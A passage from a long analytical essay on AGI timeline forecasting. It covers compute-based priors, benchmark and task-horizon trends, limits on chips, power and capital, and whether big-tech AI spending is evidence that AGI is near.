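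David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the 2026 review, pointed out another weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra estimated how far AI lags behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but she used the result as the compute requirement for the algorithms of 2020. If the result fits the algorithms of 2000 better, progress had already reduced the requirement by 2020, by a factor of about 250 at Cotra's rate or more than three billion at threefold a year.

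### Whether brains limit the compute AGI needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. In 2008, computers reached the power Moravec had projected, but human-level AI did not follow.

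Cotra's defenders can say that Moravec left out training, which takes far more compute than running the finished program. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake is comparing brains and computers by their compute at all. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that we find the compute comparison more convincing only because we understand less about it.

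Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and showed insect-like abilities at around the power an insect's brain uses. AI has roughly followed this pattern with compute.

Cotra's other defence is that her estimate works as a soft upper limit. If a developer could train a transformative model by brute force in 2050, someone may well have found a more efficient way before then. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes brute force would work at all. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would plateau not much above the original's level.

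Progress since then counts against that suspicion, but not decisively, because developers also changed their methods. Alexander considers the move to step-by-step reasoning too small a change to be the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected, but some of his critics think it qualifies. Alexander does think Yudkowsky has a good argument for earlier dates, which is that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

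Chess shows why it is hard to separate the contributions of compute and ideas. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. A team in 1995 could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute if it had modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the 1995 level of play. But new ideas were essential for reaching the 2015 level, because the old algorithms cannot get there on any realistic amount of hardware.

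The brain estimates are not a lower limit, since a program might use computation much better than neurons do. They are more useful as an upper limit for someone who thinks something like today's methods would work at a large enough scale. Even the total computation used by evolution might not be enough. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the estimate, so evolution on Earth could have been very lucky, and another run could need more computation.

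### Two other ways to use compute requirements

In his essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, treats compute as the main driver of progress, partly because researchers find many better algorithms only when they have enough compute to test them. He estimated the compute requirement without relying on biology, using the Direct Approach, a method he had developed with Tamay Besiroglu.

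Language models learn by predicting text, and their prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. The smaller the error, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Forecasters using this method assume that a model could do scientific research if nobody could tell its papers from those of scientists. They then extrapolate the fall in error to estimate how much compute that would take.

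Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size of GPT-4's, leaves an avoidable error of about 0.14 per token, or fragment of a word. An ideal judge would need about ln(10)/0.14, or 16 tokens, to be ten times as confident in the right answer as in the wrong one. If people need 50 times as much text, they would need 800 tokens. A paper of 10,000 tokens is about 12 times longer, so the error has to fall 12-fold. Under this law, that takes about ten million times as much compute, or 2 × 10^32 operations.

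This is also meant as an upper limit, because a program could be a good researcher without being a perfect mimic. But the limit depends heavily on how well people can spot a machine. If they need only ten times as much text as an ideal judge, instead of 50, the requirement rises by another 4.5 orders of magnitude. The limit also fails if a program can write convincing papers without being able to do the research behind them.

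In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated compute as one of a series of requirements. Their threshold is more demanding than Davidson's AGI. It requires AI to be doing almost every kind of valuable work by 2043, including physical work, on a large scale and for no more than $25 an hour. They estimated the probability of meeting each requirement, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

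| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs $25 an hour or less | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Chip and electricity production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% |
| Warnings or caution from AI itself do not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
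| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |
| All of them | 0.4% |

Their estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, is at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra started from. This only partly explains why the result is so low, because the other nine probabilities would still multiply to only 2.5% if affordable running costs were certain. Dropping the definition's requirements for robots and for more chips and power raises the result only to 1.4%, so the definition is not the main reason either.

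Critics object that the multiplication treats each item as something that must go right, when most of them only make AGI easier or harder. Suppose five factors are each equally likely to help or hinder. The chance of success is 3% if all five have to help, but 50% if only their combined effect matters.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small product. But they say that they kept the steps general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that each probability assumes success at the earlier steps. For example, they expect companies in a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect a greater risk of war. They invite readers to enter their own numbers, and predict that few will get above 10%.

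The reply deals with steps that affect one another, but not with steps that can make up for one another. A war that closes Taiwan's chip factories matters much less if good algorithms have reduced the number of chips AGI needs. A forecaster should therefore combine the quantities first and then ask whether the total is enough, as Cotra did with spending, prices and algorithms.

### Updating on partial progress

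A forecaster who records only whether AGI exists would draw the same conclusion from ten years of stagnation as from ten years in which programs learned to prove theorems. To take partial progress into account, she can rule out the compute levels developers have already tried, measure how much capability each further order of magnitude of compute adds, and estimate how much capability is still missing.

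To illustrate the first step, suppose that each of Cotra's anchors spreads its probability evenly over six orders of magnitude, centred on its median. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra with up to 10^27 operations. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, that is equivalent to nearly 10^30 operations with 2020 methods. Ruling out requirements below 10^30 removes 7.5% of the probability, mostly from the lifetime anchor. The next three orders of magnitude held 23% of the original probability, so scaling through them now has a 25% chance of producing a transformative model.

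If algorithms have improved only 1.7-fold a year, developers have reached the equivalent of about 2 × 10^28 operations. The chance that the next three orders of magnitude produce AGI is then 13%. The failure to reach AGI so far changes the estimate little in either case, because Cotra had given little weight to such low requirements.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, each tenfold increase adds about 14 points.

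The index doesn't show which score would correspond to AGI. At the current pace, AGI is a little over two years away if it corresponds to a score of 200, and about six years away if it corresponds to 250. A high average could also hide a few tasks on which models have barely improved.

**Time horizons.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction to METR's method lowers recent values by up to 20%. METR puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

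The horizon has doubled about every four months by several recent estimates, and every three months by METR's January figures. Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, it would take a little over a year to reach a month of full-time work and about 28 months to reach a year of full-time work.

These units are easier to interpret than index points, but what horizon would amount to AGI is still a matter of opinion. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have results that a computer can score, and success half the time is not enough for most jobs. Alexander thinks few human projects need a horizon of years, because people can divide them into shorter tasks. If he is right, the remaining distance to AGI is short, but it may be much longer if the hard part of long projects is deciding how to divide them.

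**Help with programming.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The milestone it forecasts is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI makes these programmers twice as fast today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed of 20 times normal. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

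The present speed-up is uncertain. In a survey, Anthropic employees put it at about four times on average. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but this is probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's method gives 13 months if the present speed-up is four times and 33 months if it is 1.2 times.

**Saturated tests.** AI models have reached near-perfect scores within months on some tests that researchers designed to be very hard. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize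 Foundation. The September score was 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

A saturated test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and some tests have other faults. OpenAI found that at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, had checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that models had seen some of the test's problems during training.

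The value of such results depends on how much more likely they are if AGI is close. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance within the next three orders of magnitude of effective compute. If she thinks rapid saturation is three times as likely if AGI is that close, her forecast rises to 50%. If she thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, because tests often turn out to be easier than the jobs they resemble, her forecast rises to 29%. She should also treat the tests as largely one piece of evidence, because the same few models pass all of them. If she instead multiplied her odds by three for each of five tests, her forecast would rise to almost 99%.

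### Where current forecasts land

The forecasts below cover very different goals.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, 2026 | An automated coder | 60% by the start of 2030, 80% by 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes several fixed tests | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |
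| Crox, 2025 | AI that can automate the whole economy | About 2030 |
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | A transformative model | Median 2052, then 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it arrives by 2100 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI doing nearly all work, including physical work, cheaply and at scale | 0.4% by 2043 |

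Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public. Its two medians are four years apart, although many of the same people may have answered both questions, so the definition alone can move a forecast by years. An automated coder is a much lower bar than AGI because it needs no skill outside programming. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government deliberately slowing it. Halstead thinks his group's model, which gives 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, is too confident, so his own figures are lower.

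The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median date for AGI 18 years later than Metaculus does, even assuming AGI arrives this century. Their stricter definition explains some of that gap but cannot easily explain all of it. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would grow by 18 orders of magnitude in those 18 years, more than the difference between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Someone who accepts both dates must therefore think that growth will slow sharply, that the last few occupations are extraordinarily hard to automate, or that something other than compute will hold AI back. The institute itself says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

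## Spreading the probability over years when spending growth may stop

A prior over AGI's difficulty gives a chance of reaching AGI per order of magnitude of compute. To convert that into a chance per year, a forecaster has to predict how fast compute will grow. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and companies probably can't keep that up for another decade. If growth slows before anyone builds AGI, the chance per year will fall, even though the world will be using more compute than ever.

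### The yearly chance follows growth

Under a log-uniform prior, the chance of AGI in a given year, if it has not arrived before, is

orders of magnitude that compute grows that year / orders of magnitude left below the upper limit

The current level of compute matters only because it determines how much of the range is left. If a company spent $10 billion on a training run that failed to produce AGI and then repeated it with the same methods, the second run would have no chance of success under this formula, because the first run's failure would already have ruled out AGI at that level of compute.

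The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the upper limit is 10^41 (the median of Cotra's evolution anchor), 14.3 orders of magnitude remain. Fivefold growth covers 0.7 of an order of magnitude in a year, so the chance of AGI in the first year is 0.7/14.3, or about 5%. If budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips would still raise compute by about 49% a year. That covers 0.17 of an order of magnitude, so the chance would be about 1%.

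| Yearly growth in compute | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold, as in the largest runs since 2020 | 4.9% | 49% |
| 2.5-fold, as in new AI computing capacity since 2024 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 1.49-fold, from cheaper chips alone | 1.2% | 12% |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter. The amount added grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. The largest training run cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely, so 2.5-fold is a better guide than fivefold to growth beyond the next few years.

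These percentages depend on the upper limit. With a limit of 10^36, the first-year chances would be 7.5% for fivefold growth and 1.9% for cheaper chips alone. But the chance with fivefold growth is about four times the chance with cheaper chips alone whatever the limit, so a forecaster can be more confident about how much a slowdown would matter than about the chance of AGI in any year.

The fall is more gradual for a forecaster who counts cumulative compute. If fivefold growth suddenly stopped and yearly compute stayed flat, the chance would be 1.8% in the first flat year and about 0.6% in the fifth.

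### Whether algorithms would slow down too

If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold and the first-year chance rises from 5% to 8%. If budgets stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the chance would fall only to 4.5%. These figures treat 10^41 as the requirement with today's methods. If it is the requirement with 2020 methods, progress since then has covered almost three of the 14.3 orders of magnitude, and the 8% becomes about 10%.

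Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress would slow along with compute growth. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last, so experiments have to keep growing to maintain the pace. In the long run, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute. When compute growth falls from fivefold to 1.49-fold a year, the yearly gain from algorithms falls from threefold to about 1.3-fold. The chance of AGI in the first year is then 2%.

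Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The length of the tasks they could complete rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

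They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend had continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

More recent data do not fit the model well. The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before, while growth in the world's new computing capacity has slowed. The leading developers' research compute may have grown faster than the world total, but new training methods seem a more likely explanation for the faster progress. Progress can evidently speed up for a time without faster growth in compute.

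The model also assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still slows progress by 45%, instead of 50%. But if AI systems could replace researchers, research labour might grow so quickly that algorithms would improve faster even with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so the delays they estimate apply only until AI can do much of the research itself.

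### AGI by about 2030, or lower odds each year

Benjamin Todd combines these ideas in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026 for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded. By AGI he means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, regardless of its price. He argues that AGI will probably either arrive by about 2030 or become less likely in each later year.

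He argues that progress depends on rapid growth in compute and in the number of researchers, which he expects to continue until at least 2028. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can keep multiplying its workforce at that rate. After 2028, chips, electricity and skilled people start to run short. Unless AI by then earns enough to pay for its own expansion or does much of the research, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

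Todd extrapolates current trends to argue that AGI could come before the slowdown. The leading developers earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled annually for over four years. Four more years of that growth would bring their annual revenue to roughly $10 trillion, which he thinks would require something close to AGI. If the trend in task length also continued, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, and multi-year tasks a year or two later.

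He puts 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on its arrival after that but before 2036, and 30% on everything else, assuming no major pause. He warns that his estimates can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "the next few years" means until the end of 2029, the chance is about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. That is a smaller drop than one might expect from his argument, partly because he expects growth to slow gradually and thinks AI may already be close to transformative by then.

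The log-uniform example gives a much steeper drop. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year until the end of 2029, after which compute grows 50% a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. The annual chance of AGI falls from 10% in 2029 to under 3% in 2030. The total chance by the end of 2029 is 25%. To raise it to Todd's 40%, a forecaster would have to assume that only about nine orders of magnitude remain, instead of 14.3.

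Todd thinks the best objection is that AI may stay bad at long, poorly defined work. Developers train models most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but much of a software engineer's job is deciding what to build and coordinating with other people. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer becomes less than twice as productive. Revenue could stop growing once AI has automated the easily checked work, and investment might then slow well before chips or electricity run out.

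The slowdown could also come after 2030. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, has invested only $150 billion over the last five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for many more factories. Electricity is a small enough part of the cost of running AI that companies could pay two or three times as much for it.

A different objection is that AGI may depend more on a new idea than on compute. Todd notes that fundamental advances, such as deep learning and the transformer, have arrived roughly once a decade. Someone who thinks AGI needs another such advance has less reason to expect the odds of AGI to fall sharply after 2030. But a shortage of compute for experiments would probably delay that advance too.

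### What could stop the growth

Todd expects chips to be a bigger problem than money. AI already takes about half of TSMC's most advanced production capacity, so after one more doubling, AI's growth will depend on new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. From 2029, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year. If chips also improve by 30% a year, the compute available for AI would grow by about 50% a year. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a memory shortage could limit production even if TSMC had spare capacity.

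For a while, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that these two companies and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even if the three took all the rest, their compute would rise only three- to fivefold, or at most one more year of growth at the recent pace of the largest training runs.

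Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Todd calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales continue at the current rate, so another tenfold increase would require at least 40%. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports an estimate that US AI power capacity could rise from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030.

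Finding enough power in one place is harder still. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an April 2025 projection by Epoch AI that, if the trend at the time continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Epoch thought the industry could probably supply the chips and money, but that developers might have to spread training over several sites to get enough power.

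Big technology companies already have less cash to spare than they did a year ago. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $497 billion on capital projects and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same period of 2025, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and that Bank of America expects the largest data centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in.

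Companies can borrow for years, but their spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. The four companies' planned capex for 2026, about $730 billion, is 78% more than they spent in 2025 and equals 2.2% of a US GDP of roughly $33 trillion. If GDP grew 5% a year before inflation and capex kept growing 78% a year, capex would reach 3.8% of GDP in 2027, 6.4% in 2028 and 10.8% in 2029. By 2034 it would exceed GDP. Much of the equipment comes from abroad and some of the data centres are in other countries, so these shares overstate the burden on American industry, but the companies still have to find all of the money.

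Most forecasters expect slower growth. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports that Goldman Sachs predicts a broader measure of AI spending will rise from an annual rate of over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later, or nearly 4% of the US economy. That is growth of about 55%. If the four companies spend the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects in 2027, their spending will grow by about 37%. At that rate, it would not reach 10% of GDP until 2032. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a Brookings estimate that US spending on AI infrastructure could average 3.6% of GDP through 2032, which would still be a larger share than in two earlier infrastructure booms.

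Raising capex from its 2026 level to 10% of GDP in 2029 would multiply it by about 5.2, or 0.72 orders of magnitude. Because 14.3 orders of magnitude remain, this increase would add only about 5 percentage points of probability, plus whatever the extra experiments add by improving algorithms.

### Earlier estimates of the ceiling

Carey expected the 2018 trend to end when a run cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, which was his ceiling for the US government. He put the ceiling for a company at $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would have reached the company ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would have added three or four years.

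Growth slowed long before anyone reached either ceiling. From AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute used in the largest run rose about 3,000-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, whereas the trend would have given eight orders of magnitude. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 2018 with an upper limit of 10^41 would have put the chance of AGI by mid-2025 at 45%, but the actual growth justified only 20%. Carey had warned that his dates were upper bounds. Total budgets, however, grew more than his ceilings suggest, and Amazon alone now plans to invest $220 billion in a single year.

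Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* studied physical limits instead of budgets. It considered electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (delays inside a training run that extra chips can't remove), and concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. GPT-6 Astra used perhaps 10^27, so the largest run would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with new computing capacity, it would reach about 5 × 10^28. But even if a run is feasible, it's possible that nobody will want to pay for it, and 2 × 10^29 operations would still cover only 2.6 of the 14.3 orders of magnitude.

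### Why spending and difficulty belong in one forecast

How much companies spend in 2030 will depend on how well AI works in 2028, which depends partly on how difficult AGI is, so the spending forecast can't be made separately from the prior. Capital Economics, a research firm, calculates that the major AI companies would need $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify current investment if it continues. The firm told CBS News that this "seems very unlikely" (*Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*). Todd's extrapolation gives five times as much revenue by about 2030, and much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

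Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an easy world, where AGI lies within the next four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and a hard world, where it lies within the next 20. Suppose also that over the next decade, effective compute would grow by three orders of magnitude if the spending boom continues and by one if it goes bust.

| | Boom | Bust |
|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 75% | 25% |
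| Hard world | 15% | 5% |

If the boom is equally likely to continue in both worlds, the overall chance of AGI is 30%. But good results attract investment, so suppose the boom has an 80% chance of continuing in the easy world and only a 20% chance in the hard one. The overall chance of AGI rises to 36%, because high spending is now more likely in the world where it helps more. The gap between the two spending scenarios also widens, with the chance of AGI rising from 45% to 63% if the boom continues and falling from 15% to 9% if it ends.

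Companies do not cut their budgets after every disappointment. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after the third-quarter results in October 2026, according to Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, but it kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion. Very good results could also reduce spending if they frightened governments into restricting AI. Results and budgets are therefore only loosely linked, but a forecaster who ignores the link will overestimate the probability of AGI after a crash.

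### Three spending paths

The next table applies the log-uniform prior with 14.3 orders of magnitude left to three possible paths from the start of 2027. Algorithmic progress speeds up and slows down with compute, except where noted.

- **Steady path.** The compute in the largest run grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030, and then 50% a year as chip production reaches its limits.
- **Crash.** Growth is fourfold in 2027, but investors then withdraw and the largest run stays the same size for three years. From 2031, it grows only as fast as chips get cheaper.
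- **State-funded surge.** A government makes the largest run ten times bigger by the end of 2030 than on the steady path. Algorithms improve no faster than on that path.

| Path | Effective compute gained by end of 2031 | Chance of AGI by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady path | 4.3 orders of magnitude | 30% | 41% |
| Crash | 1.3 | 9% | 19% |
| State-funded surge | 5.3 | 37% | 48% |

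A government surge would add less than half of what the four companies already spend, even at Carey's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, which is now about $330 billion a year. A government could do more by gathering existing chips into one large training run than by buying new ones, but that would leave fewer chips for experiments.

The crash path assumes that investment returns within a few years, which is plausible if the rest of the economy stays healthy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction and the related rise in share prices have together raised US GDP by only about 0.6%. *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (EconoTimes, 2026) similarly reports that a pullback could slow growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services holds up.

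A forecaster who gave the three paths weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would get a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 and 35% by the end of 2036. But the table uses the same range of difficulty for every path, which is reasonable for a crash only if its cause is unrelated to AI progress, such as high interest rates or a war over Taiwan. If investors left because AI had stopped improving, the forecaster should also widen the range. Doubling it to 28.6 orders of magnitude would cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 on the crash path from 19% to 10%.

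## Judging whether the spending is itself evidence that AGI is near

Besides buying more compute, a larger AI budget may be a sign that the companies know something about AGI that a forecaster doesn't. Four of them plan to invest about $725 billion this year. But they have several reasons to spend that much besides expecting AGI soon, and some of their confidence comes from progress that the forecaster has already counted.

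### How large the Bayes factor could be

The *Bayes factor* of the spending is how many times more likely the spending is if AGI is near than if it is far away. Suppose "near" means within ten years, and the forecaster gives this a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If companies are twice as likely to spend this much when AGI is near as when it is far away, the Bayes factor is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and her forecast rises to 33%.

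She might arrive at a factor of two by giving companies a 60% chance of spending this much if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it is far. Since the first chance can't exceed 100%, a 30% chance in the far case caps the factor at 3.3, and an 80% chance caps it at 1.25. She should therefore focus on how easily companies would invest $725 billion if AGI were decades away.

A factor of two is too high for someone who has already raised her forecast because of test results and longer task lengths, since investors saw those too. She has to compare how likely the spending is if AGI is near with how likely it is if AGI is far, given that progress. Suppose that public results alone create an 80% chance of spending on this scale. In the other 20% of cases, companies spend this much only if their unpublished results are good, which happens 80% of the time if AGI is near and 30% of the time if it is far.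 The total chance of the spending is then 96% if AGI is near and 86% if it is far. The factor is about 1.1, which raises her forecast from 20% to about 22%.

AI developers have unpublished results because they test new models before releasing them. But these developers don't own most of the data centres. Amazon and Google, for instance, pay for much of the hardware that Anthropic rents. Both own shares in Anthropic and may learn more than the public does, but their budgets also reflect what their customers order.

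The companies' spending decisions are not independent evidence either, because the companies all watch the same models and one another's budgets. It would therefore be a mistake for the forecaster to apply a factor of 1.1 separately for each of five big spenders, which would raise her forecast to 29%.

### Other reasons to spend

The simplest explanation for the spending is that people already pay for AI. Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion a year later. More recent figures are less certain. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the figure had passed $40 billion, and less than seven weeks later Axios published *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two outlets may not have measured the same thing.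 Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one source for its figure, which is for the end of July. All of these figures are *run rates*, which usually multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, so neither company has yet earned that much in a year.

Whether this revenue justifies the spending depends on how much the equipment has to earn. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return. On those assumptions, $100 of equipment must earn about $40 a year. They expect five companies (the usual four and Oracle) to invest $755 billion in 2026, which would have to earn about $300 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of $105–135 billion, depending on which OpenAI figure is right,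 and not all of that goes to the owners of the equipment.

Other customers use the same equipment, but present AI revenue probably doesn't justify the spending by itself. One more year of revenue growth at the recent pace might justify it. An investor could approve these budgets by projecting sales a year or two ahead, without any opinion about AGI.

**Cloud demand.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other companies, and they build much of their capacity to fill orders. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use 7 gigawatts of its chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, has agreed to supply several gigawatts of its own chips and will receive most of the revenue in 2027. A company with a signed order has a reason to build regardless of its views on AGI. But many of the largest orders come from AI developers, who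 are betting on their own future sales, so the contracts partly shift the bet from the cloud companies to the developers.

Rivalry can also drive spending. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little was much greater than that of investing too much. A company can reason this way if it fears losing its existing search or cloud business to a competitor. Wachter and Wachter also cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that companies in a winner-take-all race can together invest more than is best for them as a group. For example, if five companies each think they have a 40% chance of winning a $1 trillion market, each may be willing to spend $400 billion, for a total of $2 trillion.

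Rivalry explains only part of the spending, though. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. Even then, the spending makes sense only if AI has become much more productive, by a factor of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle.

Cheap capital is one possible explanation for the spending. Borrowing is not especially cheap, since Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7%, up from below zero in 2021. Raising money by selling shares is cheaper, because American share prices are about 94 times annual dividends. But share prices are high partly because investors are optimistic about AI, so this explanation depends partly on the beliefs the forecaster is trying to measure.

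**Vendor financing.** Suppliers sometimes fund their customers' purchases. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips. This weakens the evidence because a supplier can profit even if its stake is worth much less than the amount it invested. Suppose chips that sell for $100 cost $25 to make. If the supplier invests $100 in a developer that spends it all on those chips, the supplier has paid only $25 for its stake and comes out ahead even if the stake is worth $30. This works only if the supplier has chips to spare, because otherwise it gives up $100 from another buyer. Vendor financing also can't account for most of the $725 billion, since the four largest spenders have paid mainly out of their own earnings.

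Companies could well have spent this much in most scenarios where AGI is decades away, because their sales are growing fast, they have large orders to fill and they fear their rivals. If the probability of this much spending in those scenarios is even 70%, observing it can multiply the odds that AGI is near by at most about 1.4. This multiplier, the Bayes factor, will be lower for a forecaster who has already taken AI's progress into account.

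### What the companies have to believe

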